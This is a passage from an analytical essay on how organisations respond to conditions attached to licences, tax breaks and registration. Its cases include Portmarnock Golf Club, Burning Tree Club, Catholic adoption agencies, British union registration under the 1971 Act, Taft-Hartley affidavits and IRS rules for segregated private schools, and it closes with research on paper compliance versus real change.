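Some clubs complied only on paper. Lyons reported that some let women become full members but still kept them off the course at peak times. Others charged women to transfer from associate to full membership. Beech Park, near Dublin, first asked for £5,000, less 3% for each year a woman had been an associate. The women complained to the Equality Authority, and after a long dispute the club settled for the entry fee that had applied in the year each woman joined. The Irish Times' *Portmarnock case may affect other golf clubs* reported that by 2003 the Authority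 had 16 complaints against clubs other than Portmarnock, mostly about the terms of membership, access to bars or the difficulty of transferring.

Low take-up of full membership does not always mean that a club was obstructing women. Before the Act, only 14% of registered women golfers (5,782 of 41,000) were full members. At Tuam, in County Galway, the few women who took full membership all went back to associate membership because they saw no point in paying more just for a vote. More recently, the share has reached 60% in the Republic, against 16% in Northern Ireland, which has no equivalent law, according to The Golf Business' *Golf clubs in Northern Ireland ‘could be more attractive to women’*. Part of that gap is older than the Act, since in 1996 36% of clubs in the north offered women full membership, while the other regions ranged from 46% to 95%.

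### The exception that saved Portmarnock

Portmarnock, founded in 1894, had 662 members and 625 associate members. Rule 3 of its constitution required all of them to be "gentlemen". Women could play there for a fee and use the bar and restaurant. The club said it had legal advice that its rules did not breach the Act. In the model's terms, its members thought *p* was low and spent money on litigation to lower it further.

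The club relied on section 9, headed "Non-discriminating clubs" in the Irish Statute Book. The section protects a club that refuses membership to others if "its principal purpose is to cater only for the needs of" people of a particular gender, religion, nationality or one of several other groups. The Equality Authority argued that the club's principal purpose was golf, and that men have no special need for golf. The Authority said a men's club could use the exception only if its activity had some logical connection with being a man.

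The District Court agreed with the Authority, and in May 2004 it suspended the club's registration for seven days. The club appealed to the High Court and won. The reasoning of O'Higgins (2005), in *Equality Authority v. Portmarnock Golf Club & Ors*, depended on the meaning of "needs". The same exception covers clubs for people of one nationality. An Italian living in Ireland does not strictly need anything that other residents do not, so for an Italian club "needs" must include cultural wants. The judge thought the word could not then have a narrower meaning for men. He also noted that the Authority could not give a convincing example of a club that would pass its own test. Its best attempt was a support group for men with grievances about the family courts, whose members might babysit for one another, and he did not see what was specifically male about that.

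In November 2009 the Supreme Court upheld his decision by three votes to two. The dissenters relied on the club's rules, which described it as "primarily devoted to golf". Coulter explained that the club had adopted that wording so that it could admit under-18s to premises that sold alcohol. According to The Irish Times' *Idea club is for men, not golf, rejected*, Nial Fennelly, one of the dissenting judges, thought it "preposterous" for the club to claim any principal purpose except golf.

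The majority's reading makes better sense of the nationality clubs, but it oddly means that the Act put most pressure on clubs that already admitted women as second-class members. Such a club cannot easily say that it caters only for men, as a club that refuses women altogether can, and it may lose its licence unless a narrower exception applies.

After the ruling, other clubs could in theory have gone back to excluding women. Coulter thought this unlikely because women were now members and would have a vote. Once a condition has changed who controls an organisation, the organisation may keep the new rule even if the government can no longer enforce it.

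### Why Portmarnock changed its mind

From 2009 Portmarnock's licence was safe. In 2021 its members nevertheless voted by 83.4% to 16.6% to delete the words "who shall be Gentlemen".

Portmarnock Golf Club had also been losing tournaments over its men-only rule. It had hosted the Irish Open, the national professional championship, a record 19 times, but not since 2003, when the government stopped funding events at men-only clubs. Then the R&A, the governing body that runs The Open, closed its own events to such clubs. Muirfield in Scotland lost its place among the hosts of The Open and dropped its men-only rule in 2017. When the R&A brought its Amateur Championship to Portmarnock in 2019, Duncan Weir, an R&A executive, said the organisation was honouring an old commitment and would award no more events to single-sex clubs. The Irish Times' *Portmarnock Golf Club to review men-only membership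 policy* reported that the club had begun consulting its members in the weeks before the article appeared.

The timing suggests that the R&A's policy mattered, but does not prove it. The Irish Times' *Portmarnock Golf Club votes to admit women as members* described the club as acting of its own accord. Losing the Irish Open had not changed the rule in 18 years, and members' attitudes may also have shifted over that time. The R&A had two advantages over the Equality Authority. As a private body choosing where to hold its own tournament, it was not bound by section 9. It also controlled The Open, which a club cannot get from anyone else, whereas a club with wealthy members can pay a fine or a higher tax bill.

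Royal Dublin had no written ban on women, but by custom it had no women members. It voted for equal membership in December 2021. The 42 (2021) noted that this brought the club into line with the governance principles of the national body, Golf Ireland.

In 2022 Portmarnock elected nine of ten female candidates and 19 of 30 male candidates as full voting members. That brought the number of women and girls in all categories to 37, according to GolfMagic's *Portmarnock Golf Club elects its first women members in 128-year history*. This is a small share of a membership of well over a thousand, but women were not failing at the election stage.

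The members changed their rule for a chance to host the tournament, which the club has not yet got. The 42 reported that the government had offered €35–45 million for work at the club and the surrounding area. In April 2026 the R&A was still studying whether the site, with water on three sides, could cope with the crowds. Its chief executive, Mark Darbon, expected a clearer picture by the end of the year, according to The Irish Times' *R&A chief ‘cautiously optimistic’ about Portmarnock hosting The Open* (2026).

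### Burning Tree pays the tax

Burning Tree Club, founded in 1922 in Bethesda, Maryland, does not admit women as members or guests. Its members have included presidents and chief justices. From 1965 it benefited from a state law meant to stop golf courses turning into housing estates. Under the law, a club that promised to keep its land open for at least ten years paid property tax as if the land could not be developed.

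In 1974 the legislature denied this tax break to clubs that discriminated by race, colour, creed, sex or national origin. It made an exception, much like the later Irish one, for clubs whose "primary purpose" was to serve one sex. Burning Tree was the only club that ever used the exception, and in 1981 it signed a new 50-year agreement.

Stewart Bainum, a state legislator, and his sister Barbara Renschler sued in 1983. They won in the trial court, and the state's highest court agreed in 1985 that the exception violated Maryland's constitutional guarantee of equal rights for women. But a different majority of the judges decided that the legislature would not have banned sex discrimination without the exception, so they struck down the ban too, and the club kept its tax benefit. Chief Judge Murphy announced the result in *Burning Tree Club, Inc. v. Stewart Bainum, Jr. and Barbara Bainum Renschler*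 (1985).

Within six weeks legislators introduced a bill to restore the ban. It became law in 1986, and the tax assessor told Burning Tree that he would value its land at the full market price from 1 July. The club sued again, arguing among other things that the state was breaking its 50-year contract and infringing its members' freedom of association. The Maryland Court of Appeals rejected those arguments in *State v. Burning Tree Club, Inc.* in 1989. It also struck out a remaining exception for clubs that excluded one sex only on certain days, but this time it left the ban in place. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

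So *p* was now 100%, and Burning Tree kept its rule. Its members paid higher dues instead, according to the local news site MoCo360. MoCo360's inside sources put the extra tax at $186,000 in 1989 and about $1 million a year by 2023. The Banner, a news organisation that Bainum founded, reported that the club also sold some land to pay the tax.

Public tax and land data roughly support the $1 million estimate. Burning Tree had about 200 acres of open land in 1985, though it may now have fewer. The combined state and county tax rate in the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2019) was 1.105%, so a $1 million bill on 200 acres would mean the land was worth about $450,000 an acre. Assessors valued the land of four other clubs in the county at between $637,000 and almost $1.1 million an acre. At those values, the tax on 200 acres would be at least $1.4 million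 a year. With the tax break, which currently caps the value at $5,000 an acre, it would be about $11,000.

The 1985 judgment gave the membership limit as 250 residents of the area and 250 others. If that still holds and the club is full, the rule costs each member about $2,000 a year, compared with $260 in 1981, when the tax break was worth some $130,000. The total, about $1 million, is roughly an eighth of the $7.9 million that the club spent in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Burning Tree Club Inc*. Nearby Columbia Country Club charges $100,000 to join and $12,000 a year in dues. Losing $2,000 a year is not much of a threat to people who can afford such clubs, and the members who control Burning Tree evidently value the rule more than the money. The club also keeps its federal income tax exemption, because the 1976 ban on discriminatory clauses in social clubs' rules does not mention sex.

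Other Maryland clubs kept the tax break with rules that did not mention sex but had much the same effect. At Woodmore Country Club in the mid-1990s, only seven of the 508 full members were women, while some 250 women were associates without a vote. Women there complained to the state in 1994. The next year the club, without admitting discrimination, signed a consent agreement that let associates become joint members with full rights (Brennan, 1995, *Women Blasting Out of Trap With Sex-Discrimination Suit*). Bethesda Country Club let each couple choose which spouse would be the member, a policy its lawyer called "completely gender-blind". Of its 500 voting members, 46 were women, and half of them had inherited that status from their husbands. The state had investigated the club a few years earlier and found no bias.

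The tax condition therefore led at least one club to change its rules, which meant the men lost some voting power and perhaps some tee times. It was not enough to change the rules of the club whose members had joined partly because there were no women.

### The Catholic adoption agencies

For a religious organisation, *C* can be so high that no realistic threat outweighs it. In 2007 new regulations in Great Britain banned providers of goods and services from discriminating on grounds of sexual orientation. About a dozen Catholic adoption agencies in England and Wales would not place children with same-sex couples. Cardinal Cormac Murphy-O'Connor, the head of the Catholic Church in England and Wales, asked the prime minister, Tony Blair, for an exemption and warned that the agencies might have to close. Blair refused but gave them until the end of 2008 to comply.

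This was a direct legal duty rather than a licence condition, but the agencies faced a similar choice because they could avoid it by giving up adoption work. The Catholic children's societies in Westminster and Salford did so. Others complied and cut their formal ties with the Church. The agency in the Lancaster diocese became Caritas Care, the one in Nottingham became Faith in Families, and the society serving Southwark and neighbouring dioceses became Cabrini Children's Society. In Birmingham, Father Hudson's Society handed its adoption work to a new independent charity, Adoption Focus.

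Whether an agency complied or closed probably depended on who controlled it. A bishop who thought the change breached Church teaching would rather the agency closed than complied. Trustees and staff who were mainly committed to finding homes for children would see closing as the greater loss. In Lancaster the trustees complied despite the bishop's opposition. Cutting ties with the Church let the agency obey the law and the Church keep its teaching, but the Church lost the agency.

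The regulations let a charity limit its services to people of a particular sexual orientation if its governing document said so. Catholic Care, the agency in the Leeds diocese, therefore asked the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, for permission to rewrite its stated purposes. It argued that if it served same-sex couples, Catholic donors would stop giving, its adoption work would have to end, and fewer children would find homes. The Commission refused, and Catholic Care went to court. The High Court told the Commission to reconsider in 2010, but it refused again. In 2012 the Upper Tribunal upheld the refusal because the charity had not shown reasons weighty enough to justify the discrimination.

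A Scottish agency had more success with a similar argument. St Margaret's Children and Family Care Society in Glasgow favoured couples who had been married for at least two years, at a time when same-sex couples could not marry. The Scottish charity regulator ordered it to change its criteria or lose its charitable status. In 2014 an appeal panel overturned the order, and St Margaret's kept both its rule and its status.

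## When organisations refuse together: trade union registration

Britain's trade unions acted together, whereas each Irish golf club decided for itself whether to admit women. In 1971 a Conservative government offered the unions tax relief and legal protection if they registered and brought their rulebooks up to a set standard. Most agreed to refuse, and three years later a Labour government repealed the scheme.

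### What registration offered and required

Unions had been able to register since 1871, and the main reason to do so was tax relief on their provident funds, the money set aside for members who fell ill, had accidents, retired or died. Unregistered unions could bargain and strike just as freely. Ghosh (1980), in *The British Trade Unions and the Labour Law*, counts 21 unregistered unions, with 1.1 million members, in the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation.

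The Industrial Relations Act 1971 kept registration voluntary but made it matter much more. A minister's written answer in Hansard, the parliamentary record (1972), lists what a union lost by staying off the register. Employers could sue it for persuading workers to break their contracts during a dispute, as strike calls often do. It could not ask the new National Industrial Relations Court to make it the only union an employer bargained with. Nor could it ask for a ballot on an *agency shop*, where every employee had to join the union or pay an equivalent sum. It also lost the tax relief, which *The Industrial Relations Act 9, the functions of the registrar* (Darker, 1971) called a "financial bait". The court could award unlimited sums against an unregistered union, but at most £5,000 against a registered union with under 5,000 members and £100,000 against one with 100,000 or more.

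In return, a union's rules had to cover a long list of subjects, set out in *The Industrial Relations Act 10, the implications of registration* (Darker, 1971). They had to state how far the union controlled its branches, what powers its governing body, officers and shop stewards (the workers' representatives in each workplace) had, and who could call industrial action and in what circumstances. They also had to say who could join, what conduct the union could punish, how it could end someone's membership, and how people could appeal. A registrar checked the rules and could ask the court to strike off a union that would not amend them.

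The Act also banned arbitrary exclusion and unfair discipline by any union, registered or not. A union that refused to register therefore mainly avoided the registrar's scrutiny of its rules.

About 95% of stoppages in the mid-1960s were unofficial, meaning that no union had approved them, so the government wanted union headquarters to take control of branches and stewards. Jack Jones, who led the transport workers, called the Act "a bulwark of bureaucracy" because it made a union either take every decision at the centre or risk heavy penalties for what its members did locally. Darker, who was writing for road hauliers and had no obvious sympathy with the unions, thought that a steward's power depended largely on personality and that trying to write it down would lead to endless strife.

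### How the TUC made refusal binding

The union leaders agreed to oppose the Act but disagreed about whether to compel unions to refuse registration. At a special congress in March 1971, the TUC voted by 5,055,000 to 4,284,000 to recommend against registration and leave the decision to each union. (Unions cast votes in proportion to their membership.) In September it reversed this position and made the policy binding, by a majority of 1,125,000. Ghosh attributes the reversal to delegates' growing fear that many unions would register unless the policy bound them.

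According to The Press' *T.U.C. VOTE* (1971), the congress passed a resolution in September that unions be "instructed" not to register, but also approved a report that only "strongly advises" them not to. The chairman admitted he found this confusing but seemed to give the instruction precedence. Some unions had already indicated that they would register because they feared losing their tax relief.

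Unions on the old register moved automatically to a provisional one, so a union that wanted to refuse had to take itself off. A speaker quoted in Commercial Motor said that by September 1972 all but 33 of the 408 unions on the provisional register had done so, and that the TUC had suspended 32 of those 33. An official count in Hansard (1972) gives a much higher figure for that May, with 171 organisations and about 2.4 million members registered. Either many unions left over the summer or the two counts covered different bodies.

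Several small unions, including the Society of Shuttlemakers, came off the register when they faced expulsion from the TUC. Another 20 refused to leave it, and the TUC expelled them after hearing their case. They had 370,000 members between them, under 4% of the TUC's membership of about ten million. TUC unions had agreed not to recruit one another's members, and an expelled union lost that protection. In terms of the earlier model, the TUC had raised *C*, the cost of complying.

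Most of the expelled unions were tiny, with the exception of the National Union of Seamen. Ghosh writes that the unions in favour of registering wanted the agency shop because their members changed jobs often and many were out of work, which fits seafaring. The National Graphical Association, a printers' union, left the TUC in October 1972 after being suspended. Hansard's *trade unions* records that Harold Wilson, the Labour leader, later told the Commons that the union had registered to protect its "very large welfare funds".

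After the Act was repealed, the TUC readmitted every union it had expelled except a 48-member basket-makers' union, which had disbanded.

### What refusal cost

The tax relief ran out on 5 April 1972. In a Commons debate the following year (Hansard, 1973), the Labour MP Giles Radice said that his own union, the General and Municipal Workers, would have to pay corporation tax on £300,000 of investment income. Denis Healey, the Labour chancellor, put the bill for all the refusing unions at up to £10 million over two years (Hansard, *trade unions*, 1974). Spread across the whole TUC, that is about 50p per member per year, but a union with large provident funds paid far more than one with none.

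Lawsuits were more dangerous, because the cost could fall on a single union. In April 1972 the Industrial Relations Court fined the transport workers £55,000 for contempt, after dockers ignored its order to stop boycotting a haulage firm's lorries. The court threatened to seize the union's funds if it did not pay by 4 May. The TUC had wanted unions to ignore the court altogether, but on 24 April it let them defend themselves, and the transport workers appeared on 3 May. The engineers went on boycotting the court and paid fines of £55,000 and £75,000. These fines were for defying court orders, so registration alone would not have prevented them. But the episode does show that the TUC relaxed its boycott when one union might have broken it.

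Such cases were rare because most employers did not want to sue. The Confederation of British Industry, the main employers' body, had welcomed the Act, but when it saw that the unions would resist, it advised its members not to provoke them. Employers readily signed agreements with a clause saying the agreement was not legally binding, which the Act allowed. Most also declined to help unions outside the TUC that sought recognition. The legal protections that came with registration were therefore much less useful than they appeared.

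### Accountability or coercion?

In July 1973 Labour MPs proposed restoring the tax relief to unregistered unions. John Nott, a Treasury minister, replied that the state always supervises funds that receive special tax treatment. Charities answered to the Charity Commission, friendly societies (mutual insurance clubs) to their own registrar and pension funds to the Inland Revenue, and in each case an official examined the rules. He saw no reason to treat unions differently. He said the Act's benefits were for unions that accepted "a degree of public accountability", and that an unregistered union could still carry on very effectively.

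Brian Walden, who had moved the proposal, answered that the unions refusing to register were the same organisations that had received the relief for years. He said they would let the Revenue investigate them as thoroughly as it liked, and would have accepted stronger financial powers for the old registrar. He argued that they had broken no law by leaving the register, and that the only purpose of taxing them was to coerce them into a scheme they opposed on political grounds.

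Nott's argument works for part of the scheme. Registered unions had to get regular actuarial reports on their pension schemes, and a government that gives up tax on a pension fund has good reason to ask whether the fund is solvent. It is much harder to see why relief on sickness and funeral benefits should depend on a rule about who may call a strike, and on that point Walden had the stronger argument. His party was in a weak position to make it, though, because a Labour government had itself proposed compulsory registration in 1969, with required rules and a financial penalty for refusing.

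The two sides also disagreed about whether the unions had needed to pay the tax. Robert Carr, the minister responsible for the 1971 Act, had said that a union could move its provident fund into a separate friendly society and keep the relief. The TUC's lawyers advised that this was hardly workable. The members would have to set up the society themselves, the union could not control it or make its members join, and the union would still owe existing benefits to anyone who did not agree to the transfer. Nott conceded in 1973 that the method did not seem to suit every case. Carr maintained that he would have created a special register if a union had tried his method and failed, but that none came to him. He concluded that the unions had paid the tax deliberately, as part of their campaign.

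### Repeal and refund

Labour was slow to promise repeal. In December 1970 its MPs pledged it only if the party and the unions could agree an alternative, and a joint committee began work on one in January 1972. This led to the "social contract", in which union leaders promised to restrain wage demands and Labour promised to repeal the Act and hold down prices. By July 1973 Walden was telling the Commons that Labour would "obliterate" the Act.

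Labour took office in early 1974 and repealed the Act that year. The tax relief now went to any union on a new official list (Hansard, 1974). The government kept some requirements. As first passed, the *Trade Union and Labour Relations Act 1974* (1974) required a union's rules to provide for electing a governing body and for removing officers.

Labour also wanted to refund the £10 million. It lost a vote on this in 1974, when it had no majority, but won by 277 to 247 after gaining one in the October election. Carr knew of no precedent for refunding a tax that people could have avoided and had chosen to pay. Healey relied on a leading article in The Times, which thought it wrong to use "the beneficiaries of a charitable fund as pawns" in a dispute about something else. James Prior, for the Conservatives, warned that others would cite the refund as a precedent. He had reason to worry, because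 a financial penalty is a weaker threat if those who pay it expect the next government to refund it.

### The Taft-Hartley affidavits

American unions had faced a similar choice in 1947, and most gave in. The National Labor Relations Board runs ballots in which employees choose a union to bargain for them, and it hears complaints against employers. Under section 9(h) of the Taft-Hartley Act, a union could use these procedures only if all its officers, and those of any national union it belonged to, swore each year that they were not Communists and did not believe in overthrowing the government by force. The Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), one of the two big union federations, argued that the law penalised unions to make them expel such officers. The American Communications Association, a CIO union, sued to stop a ballot that left its name off. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement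 in 1950, eight years before it ruled for the veterans who had crossed out California's oath.

Greenwald (1952), in *Non-Communist Affidavits*, shows that, without the board, a union could strike, sign a contract with any willing employer and enforce that contract in court. Its members could still bring complaints as individuals if an employer sacked them for union activity.

The refusing union was in danger when a rival union asked for a ballot. The board left the refusing union off the ballot paper and threw out any votes written in for it, so its supporters could choose only the rival or no union at all. If "no union" won, the refusing union was safe from another ballot for a year. If the rival won, the employer had to bargain with it, and a strike to reverse the result was generally illegal. An existing contract could delay a ballot, but usually for no more than two years.

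McKinney (1948), writing in a socialist newspaper fiercely hostile to the Communists, explained the early refusals by arguing that the miners, printers and steelworkers could refuse safely. "Who and what union will take over the mines and the printing plants?" McKinney asked. The electrical workers had no such security, because the machinists' union was after their members and some of their local branches were thinking of leaving for the car workers' union. McKinney urged them to sign. The piece is a polemic, but its account of who could refuse safely fits the way the ballots worked.

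Neither American federation did what the TUC later did. The CIO's president, Philip Murray, kept his own steelworkers from signing but did not object when the car workers signed. When one of the American Federation of Labor's vice-presidents, the miners' leader John L. Lewis, refused to swear the affidavit, the federation complied by abolishing the office of vice-president and let the former holders keep their seats on its executive board. By June 1951, 15,678 local unions had up-to-date affidavits. Almost 10,000 more had let theirs lapse, which Greenwald takes as a sign that many of them rarely needed the board.

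Some officers complied only cosmetically, signing the oath without changing their politics. The oath covered only the moment of signing, so a Communist could resign from the party and then truthfully swear that he was not a member. One did this and announced that he still held Communist doctrines. Some unions gave their officers new titles so that they no longer counted as officers, until the board began demanding affidavits from anyone it suspected of being an officer in practice. The board had sent 55 doubtful affidavits to the Justice Department by March 1952, but Greenwald calls the threat of prosecution in the first four years a "sham". When the board later ordered officers under suspicion to reaffirm their oaths, their unions went to court, according to *Authority of National Labor Relations Board to Require Reaffirmation of Non-Communist Affidavit*.

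### Why the British refusal held

The TUC's power to expel unions was a major reason British unions refused together. A union that registered while the others refused would have kept its tax relief and legal protection, and still benefited if the campaign succeeded. Unions were free to do this under the March policy, but the September policy made expulsion a penalty for registering.

The prospect of repeal also made refusal easier, because a union that expected Labour to win could treat its losses as temporary. A British government with a majority in the Commons could be fairly sure of getting its repeal through. Winning an election had not been enough in the United States, where President Truman campaigned in 1948 on repealing Taft-Hartley and won, but Congress kept the law.

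Rival unions could in principle have broken the British boycott too, since the 1971 Act let a registered union apply to become an employer's only bargaining partner. But the obvious rivals were other TUC unions, which were also refusing to register and had agreed not to take each other's members. Unions outside the TUC got little help from employers.

These two cases cannot show how much each factor mattered, partly because the conditions were so different. British unions would have had to let an official judge their rules on strikes, stewards and membership. Most American union officers were not Communists and could truthfully sign the oath required of them, so even a federation as disciplined as the TUC might have struggled to organise a boycott of it.

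The TUC also benefited because few of its member unions badly needed what the government was offering. It failed to keep the printers, who had large welfare funds, and the seamen, who probably wanted the agency shop. It could do without them, but if most unions had been in the same position, it would have had to either expel much of its membership or drop the threat.

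## How compliance on paper differs from change in practice

The British unions openly refused registration and paid millions of pounds in tax as a result. An organisation that dislikes a condition can often avoid such a cost by adopting the required rule without changing what it does. Officials rarely intend to allow this, but it tends to happen because checking conduct costs much more than checking documents.

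### How documents come to stand for conduct

A tax official can read a school's admissions policy in a few minutes. To find out how the school applies it, the official would have to compare the applicants it accepted with those it turned away, and perhaps talk to families who never applied. An agency that oversees thousands of schools with few inspectors therefore asks for the policy instead.

When an official asks schools for a statement of open admissions, schools that have not changed supply one too, because a closed school can produce it nearly as easily as an open school can. Suppose that 60 of 100 schools would really admit Black pupils and 40 would not. All 60 publish a statement, and so do 36 of the other 40. Of the 96 schools with a statement, 62.5% are open. The official already knew that 60% of all the schools were open, so the statements have added almost nothing.

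In the last step, officials and judges start to treat the document as proof. Once nearly every organisation has it, they see it as a sign of care and its absence as a sign of negligence. The 36 closed schools that published are safe, while the four schools that published nothing are in trouble.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained why organisations behave like this even when no regulator asks them to. They adopt the departments, plans and procedures that outsiders expect of a well-run body, because looking proper brings money and support. These structures can get in the way of daily work, so managers let staff work as they see fit and avoid inspections that would expose the difference between the formal procedures and what staff do. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as simple fraud, since participants mostly assume that everyone else is acting in good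 faith.

*Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (Edelman, 1992) examines how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but did not say what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded with equal-opportunity offices and written policies, which were easy to see and left managers in control. For *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues read about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly took the existence of such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to set the standard by which courts judged them.

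Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, found the same weakness in laws that reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance programme. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, an offence does not by itself show that the programme was ineffective. This is reasonable, because any large company will employ some offenders, but courts must then judge effectiveness by other signs, such as codes of conduct and training, which a company can easily adopt for show. Krawiec thought there was little evidence that such programmes reduce misconduct. She also argued that honest companies must buy the same programmes or risk harsh penalties when an employee breaks the law. The lawyers and consultants who sell the programmes benefit when the law's requirements are read broadly.

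Krawiec accepted that most managers probably do want to prevent offences, so a programme can be useless without being dishonest. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) called the failure to follow a stated policy *policy-practice decoupling*. A school that prints a statement of open admissions but turns Black applicants away is an example. They used *means-ends decoupling* for cases where an organisation follows the rule without producing the intended result, such as a school that would now accept Black applicants but gets none because Black families remember why it opened.

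Closer inspection by a regulator can fix policy-practice decoupling but make means-ends decoupling worse. An organisation that expects inspectors to check whether it follows a procedure will follow it and keep records, even if the procedure does no good.

### Which structures changed anything

In the best-known test of this, *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly studied 708 private American workplaces that had to report the race and sex of their staff, by type of job, to the federal government. In 2002 they surveyed the workplaces about when each had adopted any of seven diversity measures. They then used the reports from 1971 to 2002 to compare the make-up of each workplace's management before and after each measure.

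Measures that made somebody responsible for results increased diversity among managers the most. After a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds of a manager being a white woman rose by 19%, a Black woman by 27% and a Black man by 12%. After a workplace appointed full-time diversity staff, the odds rose by 11%, 13% and 14% respectively. Training managers about bias and grading them on diversity in their appraisals had little effect, although both worked better where someone was responsible for the results.

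A percentage rise in odds can sound larger than it is. If 2% of a company's managers are Black women, a 27% rise in the odds raises the share to about 2.5%.

The main objection is that employers chose their own measures. A company that appoints a committee may already have decided to promote more women, and comparing the company with its own past does not rule that out. The poor results for training partly answer this objection, since an employer that had already decided to change would presumably have trained its managers too. The survey also relied on people knowing when their employer had adopted each measure, sometimes decades earlier.

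Some commitments that begin on paper later become real because they change who is inside the organisation. Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, followed a government agency in a post-communist country that formally adopted a new budgeting method but kept dividing the money as before. To keep up appearances, it hired people who were trained in the method and believed in it, and as their influence grew, the agency began to use it. Similarly, women admitted to Irish golf clubs gained a vote on the clubs' later rules.

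Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when organisations keep their promises to regulate themselves. They studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to find and report their own violations. Sites were more likely to keep the promise where regulators inspected heavily, and where they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor records were less likely to keep it. These findings are a problem for governance conditions, because regulators most want promises from organisations with poor records, and usually get them by threatening to withhold something.

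### Private schools and the published statement

In the late 1960s, federal courts ordered southern school districts to desegregate at once, and many white parents moved their children to new private schools, a good number of them organised by churches. The schools could claim tax exemption as educational bodies under section 501(c)(3), and donors could deduct their gifts.

The IRS approved tax exemptions for segregated schools until 1965, then stopped ruling on them while it considered the question. In 1967 it announced that it would refuse exemptions to schools whose links with a state made their segregation unconstitutional. *The Tax Exempt Status of Racially Discriminatory Religious Schools* (Gruber, 1983) quotes the IRS's later admission that it never refused a school under that policy.

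Black parents in Mississippi sued in May 1969, and in January 1970 a court temporarily barred new tax exemptions for the state's segregated private schools. That July the IRS announced that it could "no longer legally justify" exempting any private school in the country that discriminated by race. By December it had written to about 5,000 schools, according to the parents' lawyers in *Green v. Miller Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (Parker, Robinson and colleagues, 1980). The IRS estimated that church-wide rulings covered more than 10,000 others.

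In its final judgment in *Green v. Connally* in June 1971, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that a segregated school could not be a charity. It relied on the old law of charitable trusts, under which a trust is invalid if its purpose is contrary to public policy, and on the national policy against segregated education that Congress and the courts had established. The judges said that Mississippi schools founded around the time of desegregation carried a "badge of doubt". They ordered the IRS to refuse exemption to any private school in the state unless the school adopted and publicised an open admissions policy and reported the racial make-up of its pupils.

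The judges thought the same principle applied in other states, and the IRS adopted it nationally that year. But its national instructions concentrated on publicity. *Rev. Proc. 72-54* (1972) dealt with whether a school had made its policy known well enough. *Rev. Proc. 75-50* (1975) replaced it and is still in force, with one later change. It requires a school to put a statement of nondiscrimination in its charter, its bylaws or a board resolution, and to repeat it in every brochure. The school must also tell the community about the policy once a year, for instance through a newspaper notice of at least three column inches, with a heading in 12-point bold type and text in at least 8-point. Each year an official certifies, under penalty of perjury, that the school has met the requirements. The school also keeps records of the racial make-up of its pupils and staff for three years.

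The IRS's 1975 rules also cover conduct. They require a school to operate "in a bona fide manner" under its policy, and they treat actual enrolment as a meaningful indication where the local public schools are under a desegregation order, but they set no figure for minority enrolment. A school that already enrolled a meaningful number of minority pupils could leave out the newspaper notice, so the schools that most needed the notice were those with no minority pupils.

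The problem soon arose in Mississippi, which lent textbooks to private school pupils. In 1973 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state could not lend them to pupils at schools that discriminated. In *Norwood v. Harrison* (1974), Judge William Keady of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi had to decide which schools those were. He presumed discrimination if a school had opened close to the time of local desegregation and had no Black pupils, teachers or administrators. The school could rebut this, for example by showing that it had publicised an open policy and talked to Black community leaders.

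After finding schools that had lost their textbooks for discriminating but kept their tax exemption, Parker and colleagues went back to court in 1976. In November 1979 the IRS conceded that its procedures were "ineffective in identifying such schools", including those that professed open admissions and published the yearly notice. Gruber reports that the US Commission on Civil Rights had estimated in 1978 that at least 3,500 segregated schools held exemptions.

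The Prince Edward School Foundation in Virginia lost its exemption in 1978 after refusing to publish the notice. It insisted that its admissions were open, although no Black pupil had ever attended (*Prince Edward School Foundation v. U.S.*, U.S. Supreme Court, 1981). Given what the IRS admitted a year later, a school with the same enrolment might well have kept its status by publishing the notice in a newspaper.

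### The 1978 proposal to look at enrolment

In August 1978 the IRS commissioner, Jerome Kurtz, proposed to look at schools' pupils instead of their notices. *Tax-Exempt Private Schools Which Discriminate on the Basis of Race* explains that the plan divided schools into three classes: schools that a court or agency had already found to discriminate, "reviewable" schools that had opened or grown substantially at about the time of local desegregation, and all other schools.

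A reviewable school would fall under suspicion if its share of minority pupils was less than a fifth of the minority share in the community. Kurlander notes that in a district that was 40% Black, the student body would need to be at least 8% Black. A school below that threshold could still show good faith by offering scholarships to minority pupils, recruiting them or hiring minority teachers.

In the earlier example of 100 schools, suppose that 48 of the 60 open schools would pass such an enrolment test, along with four of the 40 closed ones. A school that passed would then have a 92% chance of being open (48 of 52), compared with 62.5% for a school that published the statement. But 12 of the 48 schools that failed would also be open. The test is much more informative than the published statement, but also much more likely to harm an organisation that has done nothing wrong.

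At the hearings that December, opponents said that Jewish and Amish schools did not discriminate by race but would still fail the IRS's test, according to Christianity Today's *The IRS Pins ‘Badge of Doubt’ on Tax-Exempt Private Schools* (1979). *Tax Exemption and Racial Discrimination* (Liekweg, 1983), a paper for Catholic diocesan lawyers, later listed ordinary practices that could reduce minority enrolment, including entrance tests and a preference for children of the parish. Liekweg noted that a law that banned only intentional discrimination was unlikely to affect schools that did not discriminate. Other opponents objected that church schools were part of churches and that the government had no business supervising them. The IRS had received 120,000 hostile letters by the end of the year.

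Kurtz made some concessions. In January 1979 the IRS told private school representatives that it was determined to avoid harming Jewish day schools, according to JTA's *IRS Determined to Avoid Adverse Impact on Jewish Day Schools* (1979). A revised plan in February classed a school as reviewable only if its creation or growth was related to desegregation. A Jewish school that opened in 1970 for unrelated reasons would not have been reviewable.

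Congress still blocked the plan by attaching conditions to the Treasury's 1980 budget. An amendment by Representative Robert Dornan barred spending on either version of the proposal. Another, by Representative John Ashbrook, barred any rule that would remove private schools' tax exemptions unless the rule was in effect before 22 August 1978. The Senate backed a similar text from Jesse Helms by 47 votes to 43, according to *Academic Freedom Victory*, a newsletter that celebrated the result as a grassroots win.

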